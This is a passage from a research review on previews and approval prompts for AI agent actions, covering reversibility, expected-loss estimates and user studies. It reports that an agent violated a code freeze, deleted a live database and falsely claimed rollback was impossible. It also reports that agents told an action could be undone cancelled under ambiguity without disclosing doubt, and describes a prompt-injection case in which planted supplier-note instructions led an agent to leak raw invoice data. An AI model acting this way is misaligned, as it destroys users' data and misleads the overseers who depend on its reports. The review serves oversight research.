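Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions, and the clean-up could fail any of them:

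- A full record of the earlier state exists. Last night's backup lacks any changes that customers made this morning.
- The person or agent responsible can put that state back without help. If only the database administrator can restore a backup, the employee has to find the administrator within seven days.
- Nobody outside has seen the change, received it or acted on it. The goodbye emails break this condition.

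An action is compensable if a known follow-up step leads to a result the person accepts, at a limited and predictable cost. For example, a refund may be good enough after a mistaken payment, even if the bank keeps its fee.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into a score between 0 and 1. For each tool, an expert records in advance which action would reverse it, with a weight w for how confident they are in this. An exact reversal scores w. A reversal that works only under some condition, such as a deadline, scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the expert also sets the loss, for instance to account for a cancellation fee. Irreversible steps and effects on the outside world score 0. A plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a plan that moves forty files and sends one email scores 0.

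POLAR blocks any action that changes data and scores below 0.8. In simulated customer service tasks, this improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject, and stronger models often did worse with it. Kang and colleagues also stress that having a planned reversal doesn't prove that recovery will succeed. The weakest-step rule would still suit previews, because an email that nobody can recall should be listed on its own line, even if someone could easily move the forty files back. A score of 0 alone wouldn't show which step was the problem.

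An "Undo" button can also be misleading. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context (the conversation and information it is working with) from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always roll back the context, but only some of the changes. If the employee clicks "Undo" in the chat window, this may remove the deletion from the agent's context without restoring the customer records.

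### An undo can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's mistake after somebody has made further changes. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited a different paragraph, and the software then undid the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file alone so that a person could decide.

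In a similar test with a database, the agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this damage and counted the undo as a success.

Other results depended on details that a general label would leave out. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from a rich editor, which allows formatting. The usual way to undo a commit in Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, worked in the ordinary case but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to find weaknesses, so the tests don't show how often undoing fails in practice.

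For the customer database, "restore from last night's backup" could mean that the software puts back only the 12,000 deleted records or that it returns the whole database to its earlier state. If the employee restored the whole database six days after the deletion, she would lose six days of orders from the other 28,000 customers. If the restore covers only the deleted records, the preview should therefore make that clear.

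### What a chance of recovery is worth

Recovery reduces the expected loss from an approved action, which is the average loss over many approvals of the same kind:

expected loss = p × [(1 − r) × L + r × C]

Here p is the chance that the approved action is wrong, and r is the chance of recovering from the mistake in time. L is the loss if the damage is permanent, and C is the cost of recovery. If 2% of approved deletions are wrong, a permanent loss costs £500,000 and a recovery costs £5,000, the result depends heavily on r:

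| Chance of recovery (r) | Expected loss per approved deletion |
|---|---|
| 0 | £10,000 |
| 0.5 | £5,050 |
| 0.9 | £1,090 |

If deletions couldn't be undone, the company would have to cut the share of approved deletions that are wrong from 2% to about 0.2% to get from £10,000 to £1,090. Few previews are likely to improve people's judgement that much. Of the remaining £1,090, £1,000 comes from the one mistake in ten that nobody recovers from and only £90 from the cost of recoveries. The company would therefore gain much more from making recovery more reliable than from making it cheaper.

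A backup doesn't make r high by itself. Somebody also has to notice the mistake before the recovery window closes, and the restore then has to work. Zhong and colleagues' incident reports suggest that users notice most damage to files at once, but they discovered some of it late or never. Suppose that a restore works 95% of the time, and that people notice 60% of wrong deletions within a day, 80% within a week and 95% within 30 days:

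| Recovery window | Noticed in time | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60% | 0.57 | £4,357 |
| 7 days | 80% | 0.76 | £2,476 |
| 30 days | 95% | 0.90 | £1,065 |

Under these assumptions, keeping the backup for 30 days instead of seven saves about £1,400 for each deletion the company approves, which may be far more than the storage costs.

The average also hides differences between mistakes. If the agent deletes the wrong table, the website will probably stop working within minutes. If it deletes the records of 120 customers with open orders, they may not complain for ten days, so r is close to 0 even though the preview correctly shows that the deletion can be undone for seven days.

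Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy includes a related category, whether the user can easily verify that an action worked. In their example, someone turns off a garden watering system by phone. If the command fails, the first sign may be a high water bill. For deletions, the software could look for signs of a mistake while there is still time to fix it. On the fifth day, for instance, it could send the employee a list of deleted customers who have since tried to log in.

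### How well models judge reversibility

The software can read the length of the recovery window from the backup settings. Many other actions have no such setting, so a developer may have a language model judge whether they can be undone.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on recorded phone tasks that trained annotators had labelled. The models rated the overall impact of 209 tasks as minimal (an agent could do it alone), moderate (people would want to confirm it) or significant (people would want to do it themselves). A version of GPT-4 that received screenshots, the taxonomy and worked examples did best, with 58.4% correct. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. The models often rated minor actions too highly. For example, one rated clearing a calculator's history as significant when the history was already empty.

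Models identified the type of reversibility with 47% to 67% accuracy, depending on the model and the prompt. Two of the annotators chose the same type only 55.5% of the time, although they agreed on the overall impact in 95% of cases. The models' low scores therefore partly reflect unclear categories.

These models are now far out of date. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, with a different method, using pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder, and the agent can either move an image to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Each model chose to go ahead less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Other differences between the scenarios may explain part of this drop, because 13 of the 24 pairs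 about reversibility or stakes differed in more than one respect.

So newer models take reversibility into account, at least when a short description gives them the facts, whereas an agent carrying out a task has to find out for itself whether a backup exists. Pochampally also found that every model stopped to ask the user less often when it carried out a task than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A model that recognises an irreversible action in a test might therefore perform it without showing a prompt.

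Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can also carry a hint that it is destructive, but the hints don't cover how to undo an action, what that would cost or how long it would remain possible. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools with a reversibility class for each. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the class suggested by the tool's own hints differed from the one in the registry. The registry isn't a reliable standard either. They drafted it with AI assistance, and when one of them reviewed 148 of its ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, the review agreed with only 75. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. A preview that names the backup and the deadline for undoing the action avoids this problem, because the employee doesn't need to know what a class means.

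### The Replit deletion

A well-known case shows why claims about whether an action can be undone need checking. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the software community SaaStr was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. Lemkin had repeatedly ordered a code freeze, but the agent ran a command that changed the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, places the accident on the ninth day of an eleven-day project.

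The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In posts reprinted by LatestLY, Lemkin repeated the claim that all versions of the database were gone, then reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reverts database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim there.

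Lemkin lost little by briefly believing the agent, but if he had believed it until a recovery window closed, a recoverable loss would have become permanent. In an approval prompt, the opposite mistake of wrongly believing that an action can be undone is more dangerous. If the employee approves a deletion because the preview shows a 90% chance of recovery, but no usable backup exists, the expected loss is £10,000 instead of £1,090.

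The slides advise developers to compare the agent's account with what has actually happened. Before showing the prompt, the software could check whether the backup exists, when it was made and whether it includes the customer table. It could also show when somebody last restored data from the backup successfully, because an untested backup may not work.

The guide The Stack quotes also mentions that a rollback discards every change since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. After the accident, Replit began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

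### What practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. Read-only access made 98.1% of them more willing to agree, and a controlled or isolated environment did the same for 82.2%.

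One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's C drive, relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. The study concludes that people consider both the type of action and whether they could undo it. It recommends that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for irreversible actions.

The survey reports no figure for reversibility, and people may not behave as they say they do. But the answers about deletion suggest that many practitioners judge a request by its type, which is a rough guide to whether the action can be undone. A deleted file is easy to restore if Git has stored it, while publishing that same file may be impossible to undo. Showing whether an action can be undone could therefore make people less worried about some deletions and more worried about actions that sound harmless.

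People outside software seem to have similar preferences. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks. They gave it a lot of freedom when the stakes were low but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. They also regretted delegating a task when the agent had acted without a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. Being able to undo an action may therefore not make up for not being asked first.

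### Agents may act more and say less

Reversibility can also change how agents behave. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. In the key cases, the search results listed one reservation but gave a total of two, so the agent couldn't know which one the user meant. Under their standard, an agent may cancel if it has seen that only one reservation fits or if the user has cleared up the ambiguity. It may also cancel before the ambiguity is resolved if it tells the user about the doubt while someone can still reverse the cancellation.

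In most of the experiments, the action was irreversible. Zhao and colleagues then told 13 of the agents that it was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back before acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite the second match, 11 told the user about that match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

This combination could cancel out much of the benefit of an undo tool. The agents make more mistakes because they act when they are unsure, and users are less likely to notice them because nobody has told them about the doubt. If this silence lowers r from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example above, the expected loss per action rises from £1,090 to £5,050, before counting any additional mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tested a reversible action only with older models. Elsewhere in the study, the newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second reservation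 and then never cancelled.

Developers may respond in the same way. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that easy recovery creates a moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. A company that can quietly reverse its agent's errors may let the agent guess more often so it interrupts users less. The paper offers no data on whether this happens. It proposes that every rollback should permanently count against the agent that caused it, even if the rollback removes all the damage.

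### Does "can be undone" make people careless?

An employee who reads that she can restore deleted records may check less closely which records she is agreeing to delete. Road safety researchers have long debated a similar idea, risk compensation, which holds that people take more risks when they feel better protected. But driving has little in common with approving a deletion, and researchers have tested more directly what people do when they can undo a step.

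O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, had people solve a puzzle by sliding and jumping pieces. When they made only the undo command harder to use, people planned more and needed fewer moves. *The role of interface style in planning* summarizes the result as people planning more when errors are harder to recover from. Easy undo therefore seems to make people think less before they act.

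Planning less thoroughly when choices can be undone doesn't always lead to worse results. In *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, people connected cities on a map with a limited budget for roads, and only some of them could undo their choices. People with the undo option planned less thoroughly at first, but they corrected their errors as they went and built better networks. They mostly used undo to fix mistakes, and did so more precisely when the mistakes were larger.

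An employee who approves a deletion is less able to correct a mistake than the people in the map experiment were. They could still see a badly placed road on the map, but nothing on her screen will show that a customer is missing, and she will soon be busy with the next prompt. She might plan less, as they did, without making the later corrections that helped them.

Research on choices gives some reason to doubt that the employee would stop caring. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, reports that people are less satisfied with reversible decisions and regret them more. The experiments in *Keeping one's options open* suggest that this is because people keep thinking about a choice while they can still change it, which leaves them with less working memory for other things. *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014) proposes that reversible decisions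 make people concentrate more on preventing bad outcomes. If approvals work the same way, the employee might keep wondering about the deletion during the recovery window. This could help her catch a mistake, but it could also distract her from later prompts.

None of these experiments used approval prompts, so the size of any effect there is unknown. The formula does show how much carelessness a company could afford:

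| Effect of the label | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals rise from 2% to 3%, and r stays at 0.9 | £1,090 | £1,635 |
| Wrong approvals rise from 2% to 3%, and r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | £5,050 | £1,635 |
| Wrong approvals rise from 2% to 3%, but recovery is impossible | £10,000 | £15,000 |

The label can raise r because an employee who knows about the backup and its deadline is more likely to use the backup in time. In the first row, the employee already knew about the backup, so the label makes things worse if it makes her any less careful. In the second row, wrong approvals could rise to about 9% before the label did more harm than good. The last row covers a case where the label is false.

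A direct test would show people the same proposals with and without an accurate line about whether the action can be undone. It should measure d' as well as the number of approvals, because approving more often is reasonable when mistakes do less harm, as long as d' doesn't fall. It should also run long enough to show whether people go back and check actions before the deadline for undoing them.

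Until someone runs such a test, designers can at least avoid a bare "This action can be undone". For the clean-up, the preview could read:

> You can restore these 12,000 customer records and their 31,000 invoices from a backup until 10:00 on 9 December. Restoring them takes about an hour and does not affect other records.
> The backup last passed a test on 20 November.
> Each deleted customer will receive a goodbye email, which you cannot recall.

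The employee can put the deadline in her calendar and look for complaints the day before. She may also switch off the goodbye emails first, since they are the only part of the clean-up she couldn't undo.

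## Experiments on what agent approval prompts show

Much of the evidence on numbers, warnings and undo comes from people reading about drugs, browsing the web or solving puzzles. Since 2025, a few research groups have tested people supervising AI agents. The researchers changed what people saw before approving an action or accepting a result, but mostly changed text rather than numbers.

### A harmless-looking step in a forbidden task

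Hossain and colleagues designed their experiment around a problem that users can't see from a prompt about a single action. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks fine. To see the problem, the user has to know where the file's contents came from and remember that the auditor should get only summary totals.

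The experiment compared four approval interfaces:

- The bare prompt had a short description of the action.
- The second interface added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file name and recipient.
- The full log also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the full log but organised them around the consequence. The user's restriction came first, word for word. Right above the buttons, a statement explained that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. Reviewers could open the events behind the statement. It did not label the action a violation, so they still had to compare it with the restriction themselves.

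In the customer database example, a full log might record that the agent selected customers by their last website visit and, forty lines later, that 120 of them have open orders. An interface like the ledger would put both facts next to the "Delete" button.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each interface, each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the proposals were harmful. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and took the agent up to 12 steps. The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean a more demanding task.

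| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

### Adding facts and organising them

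Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the bare prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger.

Because the full log and the ledger contain the same facts, comparing them isolates the effect of how those facts are organised. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may not have reduced unsafe approvals at all. Its advantage in comprehension is just as uncertain (5.1 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8). The evidence that it saved time is slightly better, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds saved.

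The approval rates also give the sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) for each interface:

| Interface | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The rise in d' suggests that people became better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, and the fall in c means that they leaned less towards approval. Part of the fall in c happens automatically when harmful proposals look more dangerous, but people also refused more harmless proposals (14.2% with the ledger, 8.3% with the bare prompt), so they had become warier too.

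If people had the ledger's d' but refused only 8.3% of harmless proposals, they would have approved about 35% of the harmful ones. Better judgement therefore accounts for an estimated 20 of the 31 percentage points by which unsafe approvals fell, and greater wariness for the other 11.

These estimates are rough. Even if all 960 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in d' from the bare prompt to the ledger would run from about 0 to 1.1. Each person made 12 of them, so the interval is probably wider. The experiment gives good evidence that showing people more facts leads them to approve fewer harmful proposals, but weaker evidence that this is because they judge better.

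Half of the proposals in this experiment were harmful, so some extra wariness was useful. It would be less useful in an office, where harmful proposals would be rarer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposals are harmful and people refuse the same shares of harmful and harmless proposals as in the experiment. People using the ledger would then refuse about 31 more harmful proposals than people using the bare prompt, but also about 578 more harmless ones, or about 19 for each additional harmful proposal refused.

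The ledger could also take too much time. An employee who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes on them with the ledger, compared with about 14 with the bare prompt. Unlike the volunteers, who had nothing else to do, she will probably start skipping parts of the ledger to get back to her own work.

The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful proposals with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the full log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain. A preview might have the same problem if deleting a customer deletes an invoice, which in turn cancels a delivery.

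The accuracy of a statement about consequences also depends on the software that produces it. In a separate test without participants, the ledger's monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. Hossain and colleagues then let the software block whatever it flagged or couldn't assess. With one of the two agents they tested, runs that ended in a harmful effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. This supports Cranor's advice to ask first whether a person needs to make the decision. But when the software had an incomplete record of what the agent had done, it blocked everything it couldn't assess, so the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

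### Rules that lead back to a prompt

People can also approve an action when they fully understand what it does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant for a day that included emails, a ride to the airport and follow-up work. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of what the user had asked for. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. These included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

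Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions, with the recipient or the amount where there was one. The difference was in how they gave permission:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an AI reviewer, which allowed eight of the requested actions and asked about the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people set rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

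People who set rules in advance blocked 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from the AI reviewer group was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. People completed most of the requested actions in all three groups.

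The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when they saw a prompt for it:

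| Action | Decided on every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
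| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People with rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so those most opposed to an action may be missing from the last column. This can't explain the whole result, because the group still blocked less overreach when actions stopped by "never" rules are included. Perhaps people assumed an action was more acceptable once it had passed their own rules, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more.

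Not every approval of overreach was a mistake. Someone who wants travel insurance may be glad the assistant suggested it, and nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. When that call is excluded, people with rules still approved 61% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 32% for those who decided on every action and 40% for those with the AI reviewer.

Some participants went against their earlier wishes, though. Before the simulated day, they had said how the assistant should handle similar actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule triggered a prompt for an action after the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of these. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, even though the rules blocked less overreach.

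The experiment was short, and nobody could lose real money or data. Yan also added people to the group with rules after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without those people.

Yan describes the difficulty for users as "semantic, not numerical", meaning that people have to work out what an action will do, for example that a tool with a technical name will spend money or delete a file. Yan didn't test whether figures in a prompt are useful, since every group saw the same amounts. Across all groups, people approved the $12 insurance 49% of the time and the $25 pass 43% of the time, but they may have wanted the insurance more.

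The employee learns what kind of harm to expect in the customer database from the words "open orders", and how much from the number 120. The number would mean little to her without the words.

### More confidence without much more accuracy

A clearer display can make people more confident in a judgement without improving it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether the answers an agent had found by searching the web were correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

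Each person used two displays. One was an ordinary record of the agent's steps, with screenshots. The other added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to its evidence, and marked every requirement as completed, unknown or contradicted.

People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the ordinary record and 37 (77.1%) with the new display, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale with the new display, and rose most when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8. The study was too small to measure these effects precisely, and the interval for the increase for wrong answers only just excludes zero. People also found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

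The green check marks may be one reason for the higher confidence. The display relied on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green mark whenever that reasoning wrongly counted it as met. A green mark beside "No open orders affected" could mislead the employee in the same way.

People may also believe a wrong number. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

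In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people check an agent's work. They had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. In one, the program had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

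There were usable results for 71 of the tasks with a hidden defect:

| How far the programmer got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The programmers fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28. Nearly all the programmers did some checking, but it was often the wrong kind, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own code. They also often misjudged their own success, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place.

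This is one of the better arguments for an impact preview. Half of the time, the programmers never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, but when they did, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. An employee approving a deletion is unlikely to think to search the orders table, and a preview can do that search for her. The line "120 of these records have open orders" is equivalent to the test with the refund. The total of 12,000 may be more like the supplied example, which was accurate but didn't reveal the defect.

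However, she may be less likely than the programmers to recognise the evidence. They had produced it themselves while looking for problems, but she would come across it while doing other work.

Alertness may also fade quickly after people see an error. Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when failed automatic tests had exposed an obvious error in the previous task, but in only 1 of 11 cases when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, an employee who has just caught a bad deletion may be careful with the next prompt but not with the one after that.

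The programmers fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but feedback probably helped, and people who approve agents' actions rarely get any.

### Seeing the extent of a change first

Some people look for a preview without being told to. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people two lists of 30 statements. One described a computer game, and the other was an AI assistant's memory of a user's finances. Participants had to add new information and change anything that conflicted with it.

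The researchers' tool had one button that highlighted possible conflicts without changing anything, and another that also proposed edits. Six people always began by checking for conflicts, and all but one of them then made their edits one at a time. Five others always started with the proposed edits. One participant wanted to check the whole document first when a change seemed likely to affect a lot of it.

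People also used Canvas, the document editor in ChatGPT, which made the changes for them. They took longer with the researchers' tool (5 minutes 41 seconds per task, compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds with Canvas) and made more edits, but did not report a significantly higher workload. Nine said the researchers' tool gave them more control.

Similarly, 15 of the 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* asked for better previews of agents' actions, more than asked for any other safeguard. One student who had told the agent to send an email still thought it should have waited for somebody to review the text.

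But the people in these studies had just started a task and were thinking about it. An employee who gets a prompt from an agent that has been working in the background for an hour may be less curious.

One drawback of highlighting was that five of the 12 people skipped parts of the document that the tool had not marked as conflicting. An employee may likewise assume that anything a preview leaves out is safe.

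### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only the scale figure or only the line about reversibility in an agent's approval prompt.

The existing experiments tested changes other than numerical impact previews. Hossain and colleagues added tool details, instructions and history, but no measure of scale. Yan compared whole permission systems. Zhong and colleagues counted how often their file system interrupted the user, but the user was a script that always chose "allow".

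*Assistant or Actor?* comes closest to testing reversibility. On a five-point scale, students rated their wish to approve the agent's action at 4.65 on average when it sent an email to a professor, and 2.40 when it picked out the right version of an assignment to hand in. An email can't be unsent, but it also reached another person, while the agent only identified the assignment and left the student to submit it. The paper therefore recommends an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to other people separately.

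Most of these experiments were also short and included many harmful proposals. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people tested a new consent prompt on nine tasks in about 40 minutes. The average player of scalex.dev's approval game missed a third of the threats even though threats were common. Neither experiment shows how well a preview would work after months of harmless prompts.

A better experiment could have people supervise an agent that looks after a customer database for two working weeks, with 20 approval prompts a day. Each person would be in one of four groups at random:

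| Group | Added to the description of the action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two neutral lines, such as the table's name and the time of the request |
| 2 | The number of records affected and one neutral line |
| 3 | Whether and until when the action can be undone, and one neutral line |
| 4 | Both the number and the line about undoing |

The neutral lines keep all the prompts the same length. Without them, people might react to a prompt's length rather than its content.

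Of the 200 proposals that each person sees, 198 would be harmless. To find out whether the number improves judgement or only makes people warier, some of the harmless proposals should also involve large numbers:

| Proposal | Instruction to the agent | Records affected | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Delete the 50 test accounts | 50 test accounts | Approve |
| Large but requested | Delete the 12,000 duplicates | 12,000 duplicates | Approve |
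| Too many | Delete the 50 test accounts | 12,000 accounts | Refuse |
| Wrong records | Delete the 50 test accounts | 50 real customers | Refuse |

If the figure helps people notice a mismatch, those who see it should refuse more proposals of the third kind but not of the second. If they refuse more of both, they are just reacting to large numbers. The last row tests whether the figure can falsely reassure people. The description would contain a clue that these are real customers, and people might be more likely to miss that clue if they see the number they expect, 50.

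Each person would get one proposal with too many records and one with the wrong records, one in the first two days and the other in the last two, in random order. This would show whether any benefit lasts through nearly 200 prompts. With about 480 people, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit if the figure doubled the share of people who catch the late "too many" proposal, from 15% to 30%. It would need many more people to detect a smaller benefit, or to test whether the two lines work better together than separately.

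To test the line about undoing, the researchers should make half of the proposals of each kind reversible. They should compare d' as well as approvals, and count how many mistakes people undo before the deadline.

Both kinds of error should reduce participants' pay. If refusing didn't reduce it, the safest strategy would be to refuse everything. Participants could earn money for work that the agent finishes and lose some for each harmful approval.

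After the last harmful proposal, the prompt would disappear and the researchers would ask participants how many records the action affected and whether it could be undone. People who approved the proposal but can't answer probably didn't read the preview. Those who remember 12,000 but approved anyway either didn't notice that it was wrong or didn't think it mattered, and the researchers could ask them which. These questions have to wait until the end because anyone who has answered them will read the next preview more carefully.

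## From understanding to a decision

Someone can remember that an agent was about to delete 12,000 records and still have approved the deletion. People also sometimes make the safer choice without understanding the danger.

### Safer choices without understanding

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), describe how they redesigned the warning that Chrome shows when it can't verify a website's certificate. They replaced the technical terms with one short sentence, that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the button for turning back bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". For a month, test versions of Chrome showed people one of four warnings at random:

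| Warning | Share of warnings after which people turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design on grey | 58.3% |
| New text, new design on yellow | 53.3% |

The clearer text made almost no difference by itself, while the new design nearly doubled the share of people who turned back. After Google released the grey version to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

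Felt and colleagues also surveyed people about what the warning meant. They asked whether ignoring it while checking email might lead to malware on the person's computer or to a hacker reading their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker. That was better than the 37.7% with the old text, but no better than guessing. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, 65% chose everything on the list, including the documents on their own computer.

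The researchers could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so people may just have become warier of all sites, as with preview A in the first section. A grey "Delete" link beside a large blue "Keep records" button would probably reduce approvals too, whatever the agent proposed to delete.

### Figures that people see but barely use

Calorie labels, like impact previews, put a number beside a choice. The 2025 Cochrane review *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* covers 25 studies, most of them in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. In 16 randomised studies with 9,850 people, labels reduced the calories people chose by 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. The reviewers are confident in this result. Labels may also lead people to eat about 35 fewer calories, but the evidence for that is weaker.

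A small effect doesn't prove that diners misunderstood the label, because they may have known that the burger had 900 calories and wanted it anyway. But the employee doesn't want to delete customers with open orders, so a figure that reveals a mistake could affect her decision much more than a calorie label affects a diner's.

Some people don't take in the figure. In *No Impact of Calorie or Unit Information on Ad Libitum Alcohol Consumption*, Maynard, Langfield and colleagues (2017) gave people beer in a taste test and told some of them how many calories or units of alcohol it contained. Neither figure changed how much they drank, and few could accurately recall the number of units.

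Research on health probabilities has focused more on people's impressions than on their decisions. Ancker and colleagues' review of how people respond to a single probability collected 282 findings on how likely or worrying an event seemed and only 67 on what people did or intended to do. They point out that many studies measure a short-term response, not later behaviour. In most cases, nobody has checked whether a format that makes 12,000 records seem like more also changes decisions.

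### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

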